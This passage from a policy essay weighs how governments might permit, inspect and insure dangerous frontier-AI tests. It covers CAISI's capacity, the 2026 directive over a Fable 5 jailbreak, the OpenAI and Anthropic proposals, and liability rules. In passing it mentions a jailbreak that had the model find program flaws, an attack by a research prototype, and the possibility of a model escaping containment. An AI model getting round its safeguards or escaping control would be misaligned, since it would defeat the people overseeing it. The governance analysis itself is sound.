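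The White House has also considered an industry body. In September it announced an accord with AI companies, and the vice president praised working with them instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Under the plan, the Director of National Intelligence may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*). Such a body would pool the experience of several companies, but its members would judge their competitors' tests and would share an interest in light rules.

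| Issuer | Expertise | Access to models | Secrecy | Independence | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New regulator | Low at first | Needs legal powers | Can use classified material once staff have clearance | Potentially high | Slow to start |
| CAISI | Good, but few staff | Agreements with five developers | Can use classified material; has stopped publishing reviews | Weak without a statute | Depends on staffing |
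| Licensed private evaluators | Varies | By contract | Harder to get classified material | Weak if the developer chooses and pays them | Fast |
| Developer's own board | High for its own models | Full | Keeps trade secrets in, and outsiders out | Lowest | Fastest |

A combination would work better than any one of these. The developer's board could clear low-risk tests, as ethics boards do for low-risk device studies. A government office could decide on the dangerous ones and assign private inspectors to check the environments, paying them from a fund that all developers contribute to. In the United States, CAISI is the obvious office to build on, if Congress first puts its duties into law.

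### What a small office could inspect

Sexton gives CAISI's budget as $15 million, which he considers too small to assess models systematically. He wants at least $100 million a year. CNN reported a budget of slightly under $15 million and a staff of about 30.

Reading applications would take much less staff time than inspecting the machines. If five developers each plan 40 dangerous tests a year and an official spends ten hours on each plan, the reading takes 2,000 hours, or a little more than one person's working year. If three people spend a week on an inspection visit for each test, the 200 visits take 24,000 hours, or a year's work for about 13 people.

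Drug regulators have not kept up with inspections either. In 2007, the Inspector General of the US Department of Health and Human Services estimated that the FDA had inspected about 1% of clinical trial sites over several years. An AI office that inspected the same share would visit two of the 200 tests. Drug trials can tolerate a low inspection rate better, because doctors at every site watch the patients and a mistake at one hospital mostly affects only that hospital.

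The AI office could save time by inspecting environments instead of individual tests. If the 200 tests used 20 environments and inspectors visited each one four times a year, the inspections would take 9,600 hours a year, the work of between five and six people. At CAISI's average of about $500,000 per employee, that would cost less than $3 million. Developers that often change their environments would need more visits and could pay for the extra ones.

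### Discretion without published criteria

The US government's treatment of frontier models in 2026 is a useful test of what happens when officials have wide discretion and no public rules. The White House's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), called for a classified threshold and let the director of the National Security Agency decide which models were above it. Developers could then volunteer to show those models to the government. The order also stated that nothing in the section on this process authorised mandatory licensing.

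Ten days later, on 12 June, the administration used a different power, sending Anthropic an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that someone had shown officials a "jailbreak", a way round the model's safeguards. The method was to ask Fable 5 to read a particular program and fix its flaws. The company said the demonstration had found only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. Sexton says another company discovered the jailbreak and alerted officials who had not taken part in the earlier safety evaluations.

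*Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again in late June, and lifted the controls on 30 June. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, Anthropic had made security commitments to let federal reviewers test its frontier models before release and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. Sexton complains that the administration never said what had made the model safe.

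Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which had good reason to play down the flaw. The government may have known something it could not publish, and if the danger was real, officials were right to act within hours. But they could have checked the claim by trying the jailbreak on Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in a sealed environment and comparing the results. Sexton says the two models had similar capabilities, but he cites a comparison of them as coding tools, which is weak evidence of their hacking ability. With a published criterion, such as the number of serious new flaws a model finds in 100 attempts, Anthropic would at least have known what to repair.

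The directive also recreated the circular problem because it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Some of the engineers who might have tested a stronger safeguard could no longer lawfully use the model. Any order that stops a model should name staff who may keep running it in containment so they can fix it.

The voluntary framework that followed in August had the same weakness. It was ready by the deadline, but an official told Axios that the government would not "broadcast" something to everyone just because it was unclassified (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Reports described the covered models as closed-source, state-of-the-art and a risk to national security, but a person familiar with the briefing said nobody had clearly defined the last two terms (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, 2026). Nolan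 adds that the government wanted models as close to launch as possible, and that the developer's employees would have limited access during the review, which could last up to 30 days. If reviewers found a fault in the first week, that limit could keep the developer from testing a repair for the rest of the review.

Some secrecy may be justified because developers could train a model to pass a published test, and attackers could learn from the test. But an office can keep its test questions secret and still publish its criteria, deadlines and reasons.

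### What OpenAI and Anthropic proposed

Both companies published plans for federal law in June. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block the release, and if it missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan objects that the requirement would then be only as effective as CAISI's staffing allows. With 30 employees and several releases a month to evaluate, CAISI could easily miss the deadline.

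Anthropic wants a way to "block or deter" dangerous models and sets out options. An agency could act if a developer had skipped a required report or evaluation, if the evaluator was unqualified or lacked time or access, or if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe. It could seek fines or a ban on deploying further models until the developer corrected the violation. To prevent abuse, the law could make the agency go to court first, or bar it from acting on its own assessment of the risk.

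Anthropic's plan is stronger on release, since a reviewer who can't block anything has to rely on public embarrassment. OpenAI's concern about slow officials is reasonable, but a missed deadline could lead to a quick court decision instead of automatic release. OpenAI has since written that safety should take priority if developers cannot meet certain safety bars without slowing the growth of capabilities. It still points to the June plan as the way to a federal law.

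Neither plan requires permission for a test. OpenAI would leave companies free to share models with outside testers before or during CAISI's review, which avoids the circular problem. Under its plan, certified assessors would also periodically examine powerful models in internal use. But the plan's duty to report incidents covers only "deployed models", so it might not have applied to the July attack by a research prototype. In August, OpenAI asked California to cover models in training and evaluation too.

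Anthropic would require anyone who receives a model with reduced safeguards to protect it as securely as the risk demands. This rule is useful for contractors, but it mainly addresses theft and misuse rather than a model escaping on its own. Anthropic's definition of a reportable loss of control, like California's, requires death or injury, so it would not have covered the same attack. Anthropic also refers to internal deployment without saying whether testing counts. A developer banned from further deployment would need to know this before it could test a repair.

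### Large firms, delay and arbitrary decisions

An application that takes 300 hours to prepare would hardly affect a company with 5,000 employees, but it would occupy one engineer at a six-person start-up for nearly two months. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that large companies can also survive delays that start-ups, university laboratories and open-source developers cannot. Smaller developers told Nolan they feared that customers would prefer "government-approved" models from the leading companies.

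The usual reply is to exempt small companies. Anthropic's proposed rules would cover only developers that use more than 10^25 operations to train their models and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. Such an exemption suits a duty to publish long reports better than it suits test permits, because a small company's test can do as much damage as a large one's. If the government offers a shared test environment, it could accept a two-page form for any test inside it, though start-ups with unusual tests would still be at a disadvantage.

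Delay can also lead to deaths. *Out of Control* notes that the heart drug propranolol reached American patients three years later than Europeans, and cites estimates of thousands of deaths a year from delays to such drugs. Officials have an incentive to be slow because the public blames them for accidents but rarely notices the people a delayed product would have saved. An AI model that improved diagnosis or protected hospital computers could likewise do more good if it were released sooner.

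That history concerns permission to sell, whereas a test permit allows work that a ban would otherwise stop. If only 40 of a developer's 2,000 tests need a permit, the rest are not delayed. But one of those 40 may be holding up a valuable release, so the office needs a deadline for decisions and should publish its waiting times. Out of Control also argues that pre-approval may violate free speech. That argument may have force against a release rule, but it is weak against a permit for a contained test, because the model addresses no audience.

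The Cato Institute fears that officials with power over releases will punish companies they dislike. It opposes FDA-style approval, but considers the informal American system of 2026 worse in some respects, since formal approval at least comes with reasons and appeals. Formal rules won't remove favouritism, but they make it easier to prove, because a refused applicant can use the written reasons to compare its case with earlier decisions. ARI proposes that emergency orders lapse after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend them. A permit office's orders could last a little longer, because pausing a contained test doesn't cut off any customers.

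### Rules for companies, and tests abroad

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment that frontier AI rules should apply to certain large developers, not to individual models. A company's practices last longer than a model, which may change every week. The incidents of 2026 support this argument, since many of the causes lay in how the companies worked. ARI similarly proposes a standing team of examiners at each developer, modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks.

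They are largely right about ordinary tests, which a company with good controls could run under a general licence. But a well-run company can propose a reckless test, and examiners who visit to check its general procedures may not see the plan until the test is over. The most dangerous tests therefore still need individual permits.

A strict law might lead companies to run those tests on rented computers abroad. Legislators can respond by requiring a permit for any test that a company's staff direct, wherever the machines are, and by barring the domestic release of models that the company tested without one. The FDA has a similar but milder rule, accepting a foreign trial run outside its own system only if the trial met recognised standards and the agency can check the data. The permit requirement and the release ban would not reach a foreign developer that has no staff or customers in the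 country. Regulating such a developer would take an agreement between governments.

### No licence, or no test

*Out of Control* recommends voluntary testing, shared standards and a quick response to specific threats instead of licences. The best argument for this is that a country creates the circular problem itself by banning the operation of non-compliant systems. That is a good reason not to require licences for most contained tests, but it does not help a company like Hugging Face, which never volunteered to take part. The voluntary system also failed to protect Anthropic from a compulsory order.

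People who want a ban object that a permit officially approves something nobody should build. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that an AI far more capable than humans, if built with anything like present methods, would kill everyone. They also argue that tests on weaker systems cannot show that the first such AI is safe. If they are right, a permit to test that AI would allow an experiment that kills everyone, and no one would be left to stop it or claim damages.

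A permit law can meet part of this objection by listing tests that no official may approve. Tests of weaker models might also reveal dangers that persuade a government to impose a ban. But if those tests give no warning of the dangers of stronger models, the office cannot know where to set the limit. Anyone who expects no such warning has good reason to oppose permits anywhere near the limit. Even those who do expect one should not want a permit to work as an endorsement. The law could forbid developers to advertise their permits, and every permit could state on its first page which requirement the model fails.

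### Who pays when a test harms an outsider

The developer should pay for damage to outsiders even if it took reasonable care, and its permit should be no defence. Outsiders gain nothing from the test and have little chance of proving what went wrong inside the company. In the June proposals, OpenAI opposed blanket protection from liability for severe harms, and Anthropic wrote that compliance with a federal scheme should not in itself confer immunity, but neither proposed liability without fault.

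Liability alone is not enough, because a start-up with $1 million in the bank can't pay a $5 million repair bill. Insurance can cover the difference, and it gives the insurer a reason to inspect the test environment. But insurers have few past incidents to base prices on, and may exclude the riskiest tests. An insured developer also has less to lose, so the policy should make the developer pay the first part of any claim.

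A bond is money that the developer deposits, or that a guarantor promises to pay, before the test starts. The permit office can use it to pay victims within days, without a lawsuit. But a large deposit ties up money a small company needs.

Older permits combine these methods. California requires a company testing self-driving cars to show that it can pay $5 million in damages, through insurance, a bond or its own funds. American law requires a company launching a spacecraft to have cover for the largest loss that is reasonably likely, up to $500 million. The launch rule is the better model for AI, because a flat $5 million would be too much for a harmless test and far too little for an attack on thousands of machines.

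Suppose a reviewer decides that the worst plausible result of a test is ten break-ins costing $3 million each. The developer would have to show $30 million in insurance or its own funds, and post a $1 million bond for urgent costs such as replacing stolen passwords. If a guarantor charged 2%, the bond would cost the developer $20,000 a year. The developer would still owe any damage above $30 million.

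If a contractor caused the breach, the developer should pay the victims first and then recover the money from the contractor. When a government body such as AISI runs the test, the government should pay on the same terms.
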